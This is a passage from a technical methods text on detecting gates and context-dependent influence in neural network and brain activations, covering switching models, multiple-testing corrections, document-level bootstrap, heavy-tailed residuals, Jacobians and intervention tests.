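from which a fixed linear map produced the activity of each neuron. $F$ describes the dynamics, and $G$ describes how the colour and motion inputs $u_t$ enter. They fitted four versions, in which $F$, $G$, both or neither could differ between the colour and motion contexts. To test them, they left out one of the 36 combinations of colour and motion strength at a time and predicted the activity for it.

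The version with both matrices fixed did much worse than the others, so at least one matrix had to change with context. The other three versions predicted the held-out activity about equally well. In one, the inputs stay constant across contexts and the dynamics discard the irrelevant input. In another, the dynamics stay constant and the irrelevant input enters more weakly and from a slightly different direction. Later activity depends on how well an input lines up with the directions in which the dynamics preserve information, and changing either matrix can alter that alignment.

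To check whether the method could have found the right answer, the researchers fitted the models to an artificial recurrent network trained on the same task. Its designers had kept its inputs the same across contexts, so only the version with changing dynamics was right. The version with changing inputs fitted equally well, but only with a very large number of hidden dimensions and extreme amplification of some signals, which could have served as warning signs. Neither version showed these signs when fitted to the monkey data.

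Simulated interventions did distinguish the models. When the researchers disturbed the activity early in a trial, the model with changing dynamics first amplified the disturbance along several directions, while in the model with changing inputs the disturbance decayed. The model in which both could change fell in between. Nobody had yet performed this intervention on the monkeys.

The data also had limits that made the question harder to answer than it needs to be for an artificial network. The analysis used only correct trials, so it again selected trials by outcome. It averaged over trials, and most of the neurons came from separate recording sessions. The inputs were not recorded, so the model had to infer them from the same activity it was fitted to.

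A researcher studying a recurrent network knows its inputs, so they can add them as predictors, as in the VARX model, and let either the lagged coefficients or the input coefficients vary by context. Held-out error is then more informative, because the inputs can no longer be chosen to improve the fit. If only some of the units are recorded, though, the unrecorded ones act as unknown inputs and the ambiguity returns. The architecture resolves this ambiguity for a single layer of a transformer reading a fixed text, because attention takes information about earlier tokens from the layer below, never from the layer's own outputs. Any mechanistic change must therefore come from the text or from lower layers.

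### Comparing errors or comparing coefficients

A gap in prediction error is easy to interpret, but it is not always the most sensitive sign of a difference between contexts, because the excess error scales with the square of the difference between the coefficients. If the slopes in two contexts differ by 0.1, and the source and the noise each have variance 1, the excess error is only 0.01.

Whether a researcher can detect an excess error of 0.01 depends on the comparison. It is too small to detect by comparing errors between contexts, because the average squared noise in two separate sets of 1,000 steps differs by about 0.06 by chance. Comparing two sets of coefficients on the same 1,000 test steps cancels most of the noise, so the difference in error varies by only about 0.006, provided that the coefficients are known precisely. In this example, comparing the two estimated slopes directly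 works better still, because the slope difference of 0.1 is more than twice its standard error of 0.045.

One of the statistics that Pfister and colleagues study is related to the Chow test. It applies the coefficients from one block of the sequence to another block, then divides the resulting error by the first block's own error. In the error table, this compares two entries in the same row. They prove that, as the number of steps $n$ grows, this statistic can detect coefficient differences that shrink roughly as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, while a test that compares the coefficients directly can detect differences that shrink roughly as fast as $n^{-1/2}$. The direct test can thus detect much smaller differences when $n$ is large, and simulations showed the same pattern. For this reason, they recommend testing the coefficients and the noise variances separately, each at half the intended significance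 level.

Separate tests also distinguish a change in noise from a change in influence. In the prose and code example, the row ratio is 4 although the coefficients are identical. Pfister and colleagues found a similar case in the euro to Swiss franc exchange rate from 1999 to 2017. After they included past values, the coefficients were fairly stable and only the residual variance changed.

Comparing coefficients shows which edges of an influence graph differ between contexts, but when two units are nearly identical, their coefficients can differ greatly between contexts by chance. The context gap shows whether the difference matters for prediction.

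### Invariant prediction

Invariant prediction uses differences between contexts for another purpose, which is to find the causes of a target. If a set of predictors includes all the direct causes of $y$, then the relationship between them and $y$ should stay the same when other parts of the system change. Pfister and colleagues call a set of predictors $S$ invariant if

$$y_t = \mu + \beta^\top x_t^S + \varepsilon_t$$

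holds with the same $\mu$ and $\beta$ at every step, and with independent normal noise of constant variance. Here $x_t^S$ contains the values of the predictors in $S$.

The method tests every possible set of predictors and keeps only the predictors that appear in every set that passes. If the set of true causes is invariant and each test uses the 5% level, the result contains only true causes with a probability of at least 95%. This holds only if nothing changes the target's own equation. If there are hidden variables, the method may also return indirect causes.

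For series with lags, the method includes the last $p$ values of every variable in each regression and searches only among predictors at the same step as the target. When the set of same-step predictors is empty, the method tests whether the fixed-lag equation for one target is constant along the sequence.

A gate changes the target's own equation, which the method assumes stays fixed. In that case, Pfister and colleagues expect every set to fail and the method to return no causes. This happens in the worked example if $x_{t-1}$ is the candidate predictor and the gate is unrecorded. The set containing only $x_{t-1}$ fails because its slope is 1 in one context and 0 in the other. The empty set fails because $y$ has variance 2 when the gate is open and 1 when it is closed. If the researcher records the gate and includes the product $g_{t-1}x_{t-1}$ as a candidate, sets that contain the product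 pass.

With the sign-flip gate, the target has variance 2 in both contexts and looks like plain noise, so the empty set passes. The method again returns no causes, which is misleading because $x$ acts on $y$ at every step. An empty result can also mean that the contexts were too similar for the method to reject any set. A researcher using the method to look for gates should therefore check which sets were rejected, and in particular whether the full fixed-lag equation was.

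### When the contexts have no labels

Researchers often do not know which inputs operate a gate. Using clusters of activations as contexts instead can select on the residual, as splitting by outcome does. Pfister and colleagues give a minimal example in which $Y$ is pure noise and $X$ equals the sign of $Y$ plus its own noise. Splitting the data by the sign of $X$ produces two groups with different distributions of $Y$, even though no other variable affects $Y$.

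Searching the series for breaks and then comparing the segments has the same problem unless the search uses only the target, but such a search can miss changes that matter. In one of their examples, two predictors shifted at step 100 and one of them shifted again later, but only the later shift was visible in the target. A test comparing the two segments found in the target could not reject a wrong set of causes ($p = 0.554$), while a test comparing many smaller blocks rejected it ($p = 0.039$).

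One procedure avoids estimating the context boundaries. The researcher places a grid of points along the sequence, forms blocks between them, and compares the coefficients and noise variances of many pairs of blocks. The test statistic is either the largest difference or the sum of all differences. To set a threshold that accounts for the number of comparisons, the researcher recalculates the statistic many times with simulated normal values in place of the noise. In simulations with three contexts and 100 to 500 steps, knowing the true boundaries gave only a small advantage.

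The threshold is exact only when the noise is normally distributed, which is not the case for sparse features. For other distributions, Pfister and colleagues suggest shuffling the residuals in time, but they call this a heuristic. The procedure also requires contexts that last for long stretches, as sliding windows do.

#### Switching models

If contexts are short or depend on content, a model can learn them along with the coefficients. Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, describe the standard version, the recurrent switching linear dynamical system. It has $J$ sets of coefficients and a label $s_t$ that selects one of them at each step:

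$$x_t = A_{s_t} x_{t-1} + b_{s_t} + \text{noise}, \qquad P(s_t = j) \propto \exp\!\big(\omega_j^\top x_{t-1} + r_{j,\,s_{t-1}}\big).$$

The probability of each label depends on the previous label and on a weighted sum of the previous activations. With two labels, this probability is a logistic function of the sum, much like an LSTM gate. In neuroscience, $x_t$ is usually a hidden state inferred from recorded neurons, but a researcher studying a small group of units could use the units' activations directly.

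Hu and colleagues note that this model can jump back and forth near the boundary between two regimes, producing oscillations that the data do not contain. They also note that it typically gives no measure of uncertainty about the fitted dynamics. Their alternative blends the linear regimes smoothly, with a parameter that controls how sharp the boundary is, and estimates the uncertainty at every point. The smooth version seems more natural for gates in trained networks, which usually take intermediate values.

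A model that learns its own regime labels will fit the training data better than a single linear model, even if the data has no distinct contexts. Suppose the target is pure noise with variance 1, and a two-regime model puts the positive values in one regime and the negative values in the other. It then predicts 0.80 in the first and −0.80 in the second, and the training error falls from 1 to 0.36. On new text, the next regime can't be predicted from the past, so the error is 1 again.

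The researcher should judge a switching model by its one-step predictions on new texts, inferring each label only from earlier steps so that it cannot be chosen to reduce the error being measured. If these predictions are more accurate than the single linear model's, the researcher can freeze the rule that assigns labels, apply it to further texts, and fill in the error table, treating the labels as known contexts.

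Checking what the labels depend on can also help distinguish a nonlinear effect of the source from gating by another unit. A switching model can approximate any curve with a few straight pieces, so it would describe the saturating effect above as one regime with a slope of 1 and two with a slope of 0. In that case, the source's own value determines the label. If another unit determines it, that unit is a candidate gate, and the researcher can follow up with a product test or with derivatives computed from the network itself.

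## Sample size, false alarms and missed failures

The worked examples had three or four units and mostly 400 or 1,000 steps, while Song and colleagues recorded 3,072 features over 50 million tokens. With that much data, a standard test will reject almost any linear model, and repeating it for every pair of features produces hundreds of thousands of false edges. These tests can still miss a gate that is weak, rare or hidden by averaging.

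### Significance and the size of a departure

If two series are unrelated and their $T$ steps are independent, the sample correlation has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. With 50 million steps this is 0.00014, so a correlation of about 0.0003 is significant at the 5% level, even though it explains less than one ten-millionth of the variance. No linear model matches a neural network that closely, so the researcher knows before running the test that it will reject the model.

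The researcher should therefore report how large the departure is. For Tsay's test, a natural measure is the share of the residual variance that the added products explain. With $q$ products and $K$ lagged values, we can compute it from the $F$ statistic:

$$R^2 = \frac{qF}{qF + T - K - q - 1}.$$

For the on/off gate, testing the correct product over 400 steps gave an $F$ of about 100, which means an $R^2$ of 20%. Over 50 million steps, the same $F$ would mean an $R^2$ of 0.0002%. With many products, the researcher should measure $R^2$ on new texts, because 1,000 irrelevant products would appear to explain about 10% of the variance over 10,000 steps. The equivalent of $R^2$ for BDS is the ratio of $C_m$ to $C_1^m$, and for contexts it is the context gap divided by the error of the context's own fit.

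A missing term can explain little of the overall residual variance and still cause large errors at a few steps. Suppose the sign-flip gate reverses the influence at only one step in 1,000. The pooled slope is then 0.998, and the missing product explains only 0.4% of the residual variance. But at the reversed steps the mean squared error is about 5, whereas a model that included the product could achieve 1. If those steps follow the word "not" and the researcher is studying negation, the graph is wrong at the steps the researcher wants to understand.

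It helps to decide beforehand how large a departure from the linear model would change the conclusions, say 1% of the residual variance in any context of interest, and then compute a confidence interval for the departure. If the whole interval lies below 1%, the model is good enough for this purpose, even if a test rejects it. If the interval includes 1%, there isn't enough evidence to tell whether the model is good enough, even if it passes the test.

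### Millions of tests at once

With 3,072 features, there are about 9.4 million ordered pairs at each lag. If no feature influenced any other, about 470,000 pairs would pass a 5% test by chance. If 10,000 edges were real and the test found all of them, the graph would have about 480,000 edges, 98% of them false.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. It keeps the probability of even one false edge below 5%, but a coefficient must then be about 5.8 standard errors from zero to count. Most researchers who draw a large graph can accept a few false edges, provided that they make up a small part of the total. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false results among all the results that a procedure accepts. Benjamini and Hochberg showed in 1995 how to control it. The researcher sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

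$$p_{(i)} \le 0.05\,\frac{i}{N},$$

and keeps the first $i$ edges. In the example, this gives about 10,500 edges, of which about 500 are false.

The 1995 guarantee required independent tests, and later work extended it to certain kinds of positive dependence. Tests on activations share units and texts, so they may satisfy neither condition. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the guarantee holds under any dependence if the researcher also divides the 5% by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$. For 9.4 million tests this sum is 16.6, and dividing by it considerably reduces power.

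Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over repeated studies. If a dictionary contains fifty nearly identical features, a chance correlation with one of them will appear as fifty false edges. Most studies would then have few false edges, but some would have many. Merging near-duplicate features before testing reduces this problem.

Effect sizes still matter when false discoveries are controlled. With 50 million tokens, nearly every coefficient may differ detectably from zero, and the procedure would then correctly keep nearly every edge. A more useful null hypothesis is that the coefficient's absolute value is below some minimum.

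Applying several tests to the same equation also raises the false alarm rate. Psaradakis and Vávra measured this on linear series of 500 steps. When they ran three of their tests, at least one rejected linearity about 14% of the time. When they ran each test with six choices of the number of lags, making 18 tests in all, this rose to about 29%. They then used Simes's adjustment, which for $N$ tests multiplies the smallest p-value by $N$, the second smallest by $N/2$, and so on, and rejects linearity if any result is at most 0.05. This lowered the false alarm rate to about 5% for three tests and 4% for 18. For most nonlinear processes the adjustment reduced power only slightly, but in the worst case detection with 18 tests fell from 93% to 68%.

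### Why the document is the unit of sampling

A trained network's input usually determines its activations, so the randomness behind a p-value has to come from the choice of texts. The p-value is the probability that a new sample of texts from the same source would produce a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis were true. The sample consists of documents rather than independent tokens, since tokens from one document share its topic, author and names.

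Treating tokens as independent can make the standard errors far too small. Suppose each text has 1,000 tokens, and the effect of $x$ on $y$ is constant within a text but varies between texts, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both $x$ and the noise have variance 1. The ordinary formula then gives a standard error for the pooled slope that is 3.3 times too small, and a nominal 5% test for an average effect gives a false positive 55% of the time. Adding more texts doesn't correct this, because the true and estimated standard errors shrink at the same rate.

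The bootstrap solves this by resampling whole documents:

1. Draw as many documents as the sample contains, with replacement, and keep all the tokens of each document in their original order.
2. Refit the model and recompute the quantity of interest, such as a coefficient or a context gap.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form an approximate confidence interval.

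Least squares needs only the sums of $w_t w_t^\top$ and $w_t y_t$, so the researcher can save computation by storing these sums for each document and adding them up again for each draw. The researcher should also group documents that share long passages, such as emails that quote one another, and draw each group as a whole.

Tsay's test needs a similar correction. Let $s_d$ be the sum of $v_t r_t$ over document $d$, where $v_t$ again holds the part of each product that the linear model cannot fit. The version of the test that allows for changing variance becomes

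$$W = \Big(\sum_d s_d\Big)^{\!\top} \Big(\sum_d s_d s_d^\top\Big)^{-1} \Big(\sum_d s_d\Big).$$

The chi-square distribution is a good approximation only when there are many more documents than products, however many tokens each document has.

### Simulating the test under the linear model

For tests without a reliable formula, the researcher can simulate the fitted linear model as Mahdi's package does, but with real residuals in place of normal noise:

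1. Fit the model to the real texts and compute the test statistic.
2. For each real text, simulate one of the same length. Start from its first $p$ activation vectors, then apply the fitted equation repeatedly, each time adding a residual vector drawn at random from the real ones. Drawing whole vectors preserves the correlations between units at the same step.
3. Refit the model to the simulated texts, using the same method to choose the lags and the penalty.
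4. Recompute the test statistic from the new residuals.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 999 times, and see how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the real one.

Skipping the refit in step 3 would give the wrong threshold. In the earlier Ljung-Box example, the threshold would be 18.3 instead of 15.5.

With 999 simulations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction over 9.4 million pairs. Instead, the researcher can record the largest statistic across all pairs in each simulation and use the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold for every pair. This threshold accounts for whatever dependence between tests the simulation reproduces. A rejection could still come from changes in noise along the text rather than from a gate, because drawing residuals at random removes those changes from the simulations.

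#### Sparse features

The simulation works poorly for sparse autoencoder features that cannot go below zero. If a feature is active at 1% of tokens, its activation at the other 99% is zero, so the residual there is minus the prediction. When the simulation adds such a residual to the prediction for another step, it produces a small difference between two predictions, which is negative about half the time. The simulated series therefore contains almost no exact zeros, although the real series is almost entirely zeros. A test such as BDS could reject the linear model because of this difference alone.

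Setting negative simulated values to zero makes the series look more realistic, but it changes the null hypothesis to a linear model followed by a threshold. That may be a better hypothesis for features that are never negative. To test it, the researcher would have to estimate the coefficients with the threshold included, because the least-squares coefficients were fitted without it.

Researchers can run the document version of Tsay's test without simulating activations. They multiply each $s_d$ by $+1$ or $-1$ at random, recompute $W$, and repeat this many times. If the products add nothing, the real $W$ should be typical of the recomputed values. Using the same signs for every pair of features also preserves the dependence between tests.

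Rare features remain difficult to test. If two features are each active at 1% of tokens, independently, they coincide at one token in 10,000, or about ten times in 100,000 tokens. If those ten tokens come from five documents, nearly all the information about the product comes from five values of $s_d$. These have 32 possible sign patterns, and reversing every sign leaves $W$ unchanged, so the p-value can hardly fall below 2/32, or about 6%. The test would almost never reject at the 5% level, however strong the gate.

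### Heavy tails

The usual thresholds also assume that extreme residuals are rare enough for certain moments to be finite, where the $k$-th moment is the average of the residual's $k$-th power. *Robustness of Power Properties of Non-linearity Tests* (Vavra, 2012) lists the requirement for each test. BDS needs finite moments up to the second, Tsay's test up to the fourth, and the McLeod-Li test up to the eighth, or the fourth if it uses absolute residuals instead of squares. A Student's t distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom has finite moments only below the $d$-th, so with three degrees of freedom it fails the condition for Tsay's test.

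A few extreme tokens can dominate the calculation, even though a network's activations on a finite collection of texts have a largest value and therefore finite moments. Suppose 10,000 residuals have a standard deviation of 1 and one further residual equals 50. This one value increases the denominator of the squared-residual autocorrelation about 300-fold. A true autocorrelation of 0.2 among the other squares would be estimated as roughly 0.001, and the McLeod-Li test would miss it.

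Vavra simulated how heavy tails affect several tests, apparently using the absolute-residual version of McLeod-Li. The table gives the percentage of 200-step series that two of the tests rejected, averaged over several parameter settings for each process.

| Process | BDS, normal noise | BDS, t noise (3 d.f.) | McLeod-Li, normal noise | McLeod-Li, t noise (3 d.f.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
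| Past value times past noise (bilinear) | 47 | 83 | 28 | 88 |
| Effect of past noise switches at a threshold | 23 | 45 | 10 | 39 |

Heavy tails hardly changed the false alarm rate, but they usually raised the rejection rate for nonlinear processes. The number of moments a test requires was a poor guide to its sensitivity to heavy tails. Vavra compared six heavy-tailed distributions with normal noise for each of nine nonlinear processes. At 1,000 steps, the rejection rate changed significantly in 57% of comparisons for both BDS and Tsay's test, but in only 33% for the neural-network test, which requires six moments. Skewed noise changed the rate more often, in 78% of comparisons for BDS, 76% for Tsay's test and 56% for the neural-network test. Autoencoder features are often strongly skewed, so rejection rates may shift for them too. None of the simulated distributions consisted mostly of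 zeros, so the results don't show how the tests behave on such data.

### Gates too weak to detect

The tests have much less power when a coefficient varies only a little. In the earlier simulations by Bisaglia and Gerolimetto, a coefficient switched at random between −0.5 and 0.4, and BDS rejected every series of 1,000 steps. Vavra simulated a coefficient that changed at every step by a smaller random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in most settings. At 1,000 steps, BDS rejected 29% of these series on average and Tsay's test 11%. The BDS rejection rate differed by about 80 percentage points between the most and least favourable settings, so a published power figure may be a poor guide to the test's power on a particular network.

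Averaging can make a gate this weak even if each individual gate is strong. Suppose a researcher records only the averages of the source, gate and target over $k$ independent copies of the on/off example, each with its own gate. The product of the average source and the average gate then explains $20\%/k$ of the residual variance, or 2% for ten copies and 0.2% for a hundred. If all the copies share one gate, the product still explains 20%. Averaging over blocks of tokens similarly weakens the evidence for a fast gate, but not for one that keeps its state throughout each block. Researchers should therefore run the tests before averaging neurons or tokens.

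Measurement noise also weakens the evidence. If the recorded source contains noise as large as the signal, the product of source and gate explains 9% of the residual variance instead of 20%. If the recorded gate is equally noisy as well, the share falls to 5%. Raw activations have no measurement noise, but autoencoder features are imperfect estimates of what the network represents, so their errors could have this effect. Psaradakis and Vávra found only a modest loss of power when the noise variance was at most 6.5% of the signal's variance.

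#### Linear models of the brain

Neuroscientists have argued over whether such effects explain the success of linear models of brain activity. In *Macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics are best described by linear models*, Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues (2023) fitted linear and nonlinear models to functional MRI scans of 700 people and to electrical recordings from inside the skulls of 122 patients, all at rest. Linear autoregressions predicted held-out data at least as well as the nonlinear models, including deep networks. But on the MRI data, every model failed a test for residual autocorrelation.

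High explained variance was again weak evidence. In the electrical recordings, a baseline that predicts no change between samples explained a median of more than 97% of the variance. A deep network did no better, although its score would have looked excellent without the baseline for comparison.

Individual neurons are nonlinear, so Nozari and colleagues looked for reasons why recordings might look linear. They simulated a saturating effect and averaged it over independent pairs of signals. Averaging as few as five pairs made the relationship nearly linear, though correlation between the pairs weakened this effect. Smoothing over time also removed the nonlinearity, and noise as strong as the signal hid it completely. With about 1,000 samples and 40 or more input dimensions, their best nonlinear method predicted no better than a linear one, even without noise or averaging. This last result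 matters most for language models, whose activations may have thousands of dimensions. A nonlinear model that fails to beat the linear one may have too little data to learn the nonlinearity.

Later studies dispute how linear these signals are. *The influence of nonlinear resonance on human cortical oscillations* reports significant higher-order structure in 81.6% of scalp electrode channels and 67.9% of those inside the skull. These percentages don't measure how much a nonlinear model would improve prediction, so they are compatible with the findings of Nozari and colleagues. *Task-induced topological and geometrical changes in whole-brain dynamics predict cognitive individual differences* tested prediction directly, using one nonlinear model per person for both rest and a memory task. On scans from another visit, these models predicted better than several linear models. Combining rest and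 task may have made the nonlinearity easier to see, since separate linear models can fit each one even when no single linear model fits both.

### Good fits with wrong edges

More data and better predictions do not guarantee correct edges. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that sophisticated methods for inferring a neural circuit's connections from its activity tended to link neurons that were highly correlated but not connected, even with unlimited data from every cell. The error arises when the fitted model differs from the true dynamics, because the model then cannot fully explain the correlation through the real connections. The bystander's false edge in the worked example is a small case of this error.

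Strong connections make the problem worse because they leave fewer distinct patterns of activity to learn from. In a simulation from *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011), a few "command" neurons drove the rest into frequent synchronous bursts, and the estimated connections did not match the true ones, even among the weakly connected neurons. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) finds that recovery is best at an intermediate level of activity, but only partial even there. Das and Fiete suggest suppressing activity to push the circuit far from its usual state, which might reduce the bias.

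A fitted model can recover a network's connection strengths when it suits the network. In *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (2026), the estimated and true connection strengths in a simulated network had a correlation of 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory ones. The theory behind the method places conditions on the connections, the network's state and how its neurons produce spikes. A linear model does not match a gated network this closely.

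A missing common driver can produce a false edge even when the linear model is correctly specified. Suppose a hidden unit $h$ drives two recorded units with different delays:

$$a_t = h_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad b_t = h_{t-2} + e'_t,$$

where $h$ and both noise terms are independent standard normal variables. A one-lag model of $a$ and $b$ gives $a$ a slope of 0.5 in the equation for $b$, although neither unit acts on the other. The residuals are exactly independent and normal, so the tests for autocorrelation, changing variance, missing products and changing coefficients have nothing to detect. With more data, the estimated slope converges to 0.5, not to zero.

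## Confirming a gate and deciding which graph to report

A hidden common driver can create a false edge in the influence graph without any sign of it in the residuals. With most time series, the researcher has only the recordings and cannot check further. With a trained network, the researcher also has the equations, and can compute how a small change in one unit would alter another with everything else held fixed, including unrecorded units. In the hidden-driver example, the derivative of $b_t$ with respect to $a_{t-1}$ is zero at every step, although the fitted slope is 0.5.

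Researchers who lack the equations have to estimate such derivatives from data. *Characterizing control between interacting subsystems with deep Jacobian estimation* argues for doing so because linear methods cannot adequately describe how context changes one subsystem's control over another.

### The Jacobian along real inputs

The researcher runs a recurrent network on real texts and computes, at every step, the derivative of each unit with respect to each unit one step earlier:

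$$J_t(i,j) = \frac{\partial x_{t,i}}{\partial x_{t-1,j}} .$$

Automatic differentiation gives these values without estimation error. If the influence of $j$ on $i$ is constant, $J_t(i,j)$ is the same number at every step of every text, so the researcher records its mean and standard deviation across steps.

In the worked example, $y_t = g_{t-1}x_{t-1} + e_t$, so the derivative of $y_t$ with respect to $x_{t-1}$ is the gate $g_{t-1}$. The table compares the derivatives with the pooled slopes for the case where the researcher has also recorded the bystander $z$.

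| Gate values | Unit | Pooled slope | Mean derivative | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | source $x$ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 or 1 | gate $g$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 or 1 | bystander $z$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 or −1 | source $x$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 or −1 | gate $g$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 or −1 | bystander $z$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The derivative's standard deviation distinguishes the source and the gate from the bystander, even where the source and gate have pooled slopes of zero. If the derivative varies independently of the source, constant coefficients add a prediction error equal to the derivative's variance times the source's variance. For the on/off gate, this added error is $0.5^2 \times 1 = 0.25$, the difference between the pooled error of 1.25 and the attainable error of 1.

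A derivative can also vary because the effect is curved, as when it saturates. To distinguish this from a gate, the researcher plots the derivative against the source's own value and against the values of other units. The derivative of a saturating effect depends only on the source. In the worked example, the derivative depends on $g$, and the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 y_t / \partial x_{t-1}\,\partial g_{t-1}$ is 1. It would be zero if the two units' contributions were added, even if each were curved.

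A gate that operates rarely has little effect on the standard deviation, so the extreme values need to be examined separately. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did this to find gating words, keeping as candidates every word that changed the input Jacobian by more than 0.1 in total size, a cutoff they call arbitrary. Besides words such as "not", the list included "zero", "two" and "poisoning", which are not obvious modifiers. To see what each word did, they then computed how it changed the effect of 100 positive and 100 negative words on the network's output. "The" changed almost nothing, and "extremely" strengthened words of both kinds. "Not" shifted the effect of positive words in the negative direction and the effect of negative words in the positive direction.

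The derivatives should come from states that the network reaches. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), which tests models of a simulated zebrafish circuit, instead sets the outside inputs to zero and gives all neurons the same activity. It averages the Jacobians from eleven such states, because a neuron that was saturated in a single state would appear to have no influence. This suits a search for fixed wiring, but it could mislead in a test for a gate, because the inputs that operate the gate are absent and averaging hides any variation between states.

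### What the gate adds to the derivative

In an LSTM, a change in another unit's output $h_{t-1,j}$ acts on a memory cell partly by moving the forget gate:

$$\frac{\partial C_{t,i}}{\partial h_{t-1,j}} = C_{t-1,i}\, f_{t,i}\,(1-f_{t,i})\, U_f(i,j) + \dots$$

The omitted terms come from the input gate and the candidate, and have a similar form. The term shown is proportional to the cell's content, just as the derivative with respect to $g$ in the worked example equals $x$. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) similarly splits the Jacobians of the LSTM and the GRU into a part that carries the state forward and a correction for mixing between units.

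Some published Jacobians leave such terms out. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) computes the weights from a gating network, then treats them as constants when it differentiates. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) treats some components of a transformer as constants and obtains a nearly exact local linear description of its next-token prediction. This doesn't support a fixed-lag model, because the matrix can change with the input. A researcher looking for gates needs both kinds of Jacobian, because the one with constant gates shows how strongly the source acts at the current setting, but only the full one shows which units would change that setting.

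### Small changes and large ones

A derivative describes only a very small change. For the earlier gate that opens when $|x| > 1$, the derivative with respect to $x$ is 1 when the gate is open, 32% of the time, and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.32. The pooled slope is 0.80, and the difference of 0.48 comes from the jumps at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, where the derivative does not exist.

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) partly answer how often this matters in a language model. They studied the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each transformer layer that processes one token at a time, in Pythia models. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the MLP's input and another on its output, with a penalty that favours a sparse Jacobian between the two sets of features. Then they lowered single input features by 1, a large change given a median value of 2.5.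 In 97.7% of 10 million feature pairs, the Jacobian predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly. Many of the nonlinear pairs had a threshold below which the output feature stayed at zero.

The result is encouraging for the use of local derivatives, but it does not rule out gates. Farnik and colleagues varied one input feature at a time, and a gated product $g x$ is linear in $x$ when $g$ is fixed. Their training also made the relationships more linear than those between ordinary autoencoder features. They computed derivatives only between active features, 32 on each side, which reduced about a billion entries per token to 1,024, so the derivatives can't show what would happen if an inactive feature became active.

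### Jacobians across the layers of a transformer

Since same-layer derivatives between tokens are zero, the source in a transformer must come from a lower layer than the target. For a source feature with direction $d_j$ in the lower layer, and an active target feature that the autoencoder reads with weights $w_i$ in the upper layer, the influence at lag $k$ is

$$w_i^\top\, \frac{\partial v^{\text{upper}}_t}{\partial v^{\text{lower}}_{t-k}}\; d_j ,$$

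where $v$ is the layer's activation vector. One backward pass from the target feature gives this value for every source feature at every earlier token, so the researcher never needs to store the full matrix.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes Jacobians of this kind, from the activation at one token to the final layer at the same and all later tokens. It averages them over token positions and 1,000 prompts, because the Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with the use of that concept in the current context. A researcher testing a fixed-lag graph needs the variation between prompts that this averaging removes, and should also keep the lags separate, since the average over later tokens merges them.

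### Changing the source with the gate open and closed

An intervention can confirm a gate without relying on small changes. The researcher stops the network at a step, sets the gate open, sets the source to a low and then a high value, and records the target each time. They repeat this with the gate closed. Everything else, including the next input, stays the same, so the noise cancels. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two effects:

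$$\Delta = \big[y(1,\text{open}) - y(-1,\text{open})\big] - \big[y(1,\text{closed}) - y(-1,\text{closed})\big],$$

where the numbers are values of the source. For the on/off gate, $\Delta = 2 - 0 = 2$, and for the sign-flip gate, with −1 as the closed state, $\Delta = 2 - (-2) = 4$. If the source and the supposed gate act on the target separately, $\Delta$ is zero even when both effects are curved. Changing the bystander leaves $y$ the same in either state.

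The LSTM of Lakretz and colleagues would be a good candidate for this kind of test. They inferred from weights and activity that unit 1150 helps to protect the stored grammatical number of the subject. A direct test would hold unit 1150 at its usual value between subject and verb, switch the intervening noun from singular to plural, and measure the change in the cell states of units 776 and 988. It would then repeat the switch with unit 1150 held at the negative value it normally takes after the verb. If the inference is right, switching the noun should change the cell states much more in the second case.

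Both units should take values that occur together in real texts. Combining a closed gate with a source value that only appears when the gate is open may put the network in a state it never normally reaches, and the result would then be weak evidence about how the network normally operates. It also helps to repeat the test with unrelated units in place of the supposed gate, to see how large $\Delta$ usually is.

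### Switching between linear models

If the Jacobian varies, the researcher may still want a linear description that changes with the state. The older approach starts from fixed points, which are states the network maps to themselves. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) traces this approach to Sussillo and Barak, who searched for states $h$ that minimise $\tfrac12\|f(u,h)-h\|^2$ and used the Jacobian at each one to describe the dynamics nearby. However, it is often unclear which fixed point applies to a given state, and small errors build up when the linear models run for many steps.

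Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, addressed both problems by training a network together with its own linear approximation. The approximation has a separate state $a_t$, and a small auxiliary network $\psi$ chooses the point $\bar h_t$ around which to linearise:

$$a_t = \bar h_t + J(\bar h_t)\,(a_{t-1} - \bar h_t) + G(\bar h_t)\,(u_t - u^*), \qquad \bar h_t = \psi(a_{t-1}).$$

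$J$ and $G$ are the main network's Jacobians with respect to its state and its input, and $u^*$ is a reference input. The training loss is a weighted sum of four terms. The first two measure how well the network and the approximation each perform the task. The third, $\sum_t \|\bar h_t - f(u^*, \bar h_t)\|^2$, pushes the chosen points toward fixed points, and the fourth, $\sum_t \|a_t - h_t\|^2$, keeps the two states close. In the task below, the weights were 1, 1, 100 and 10.

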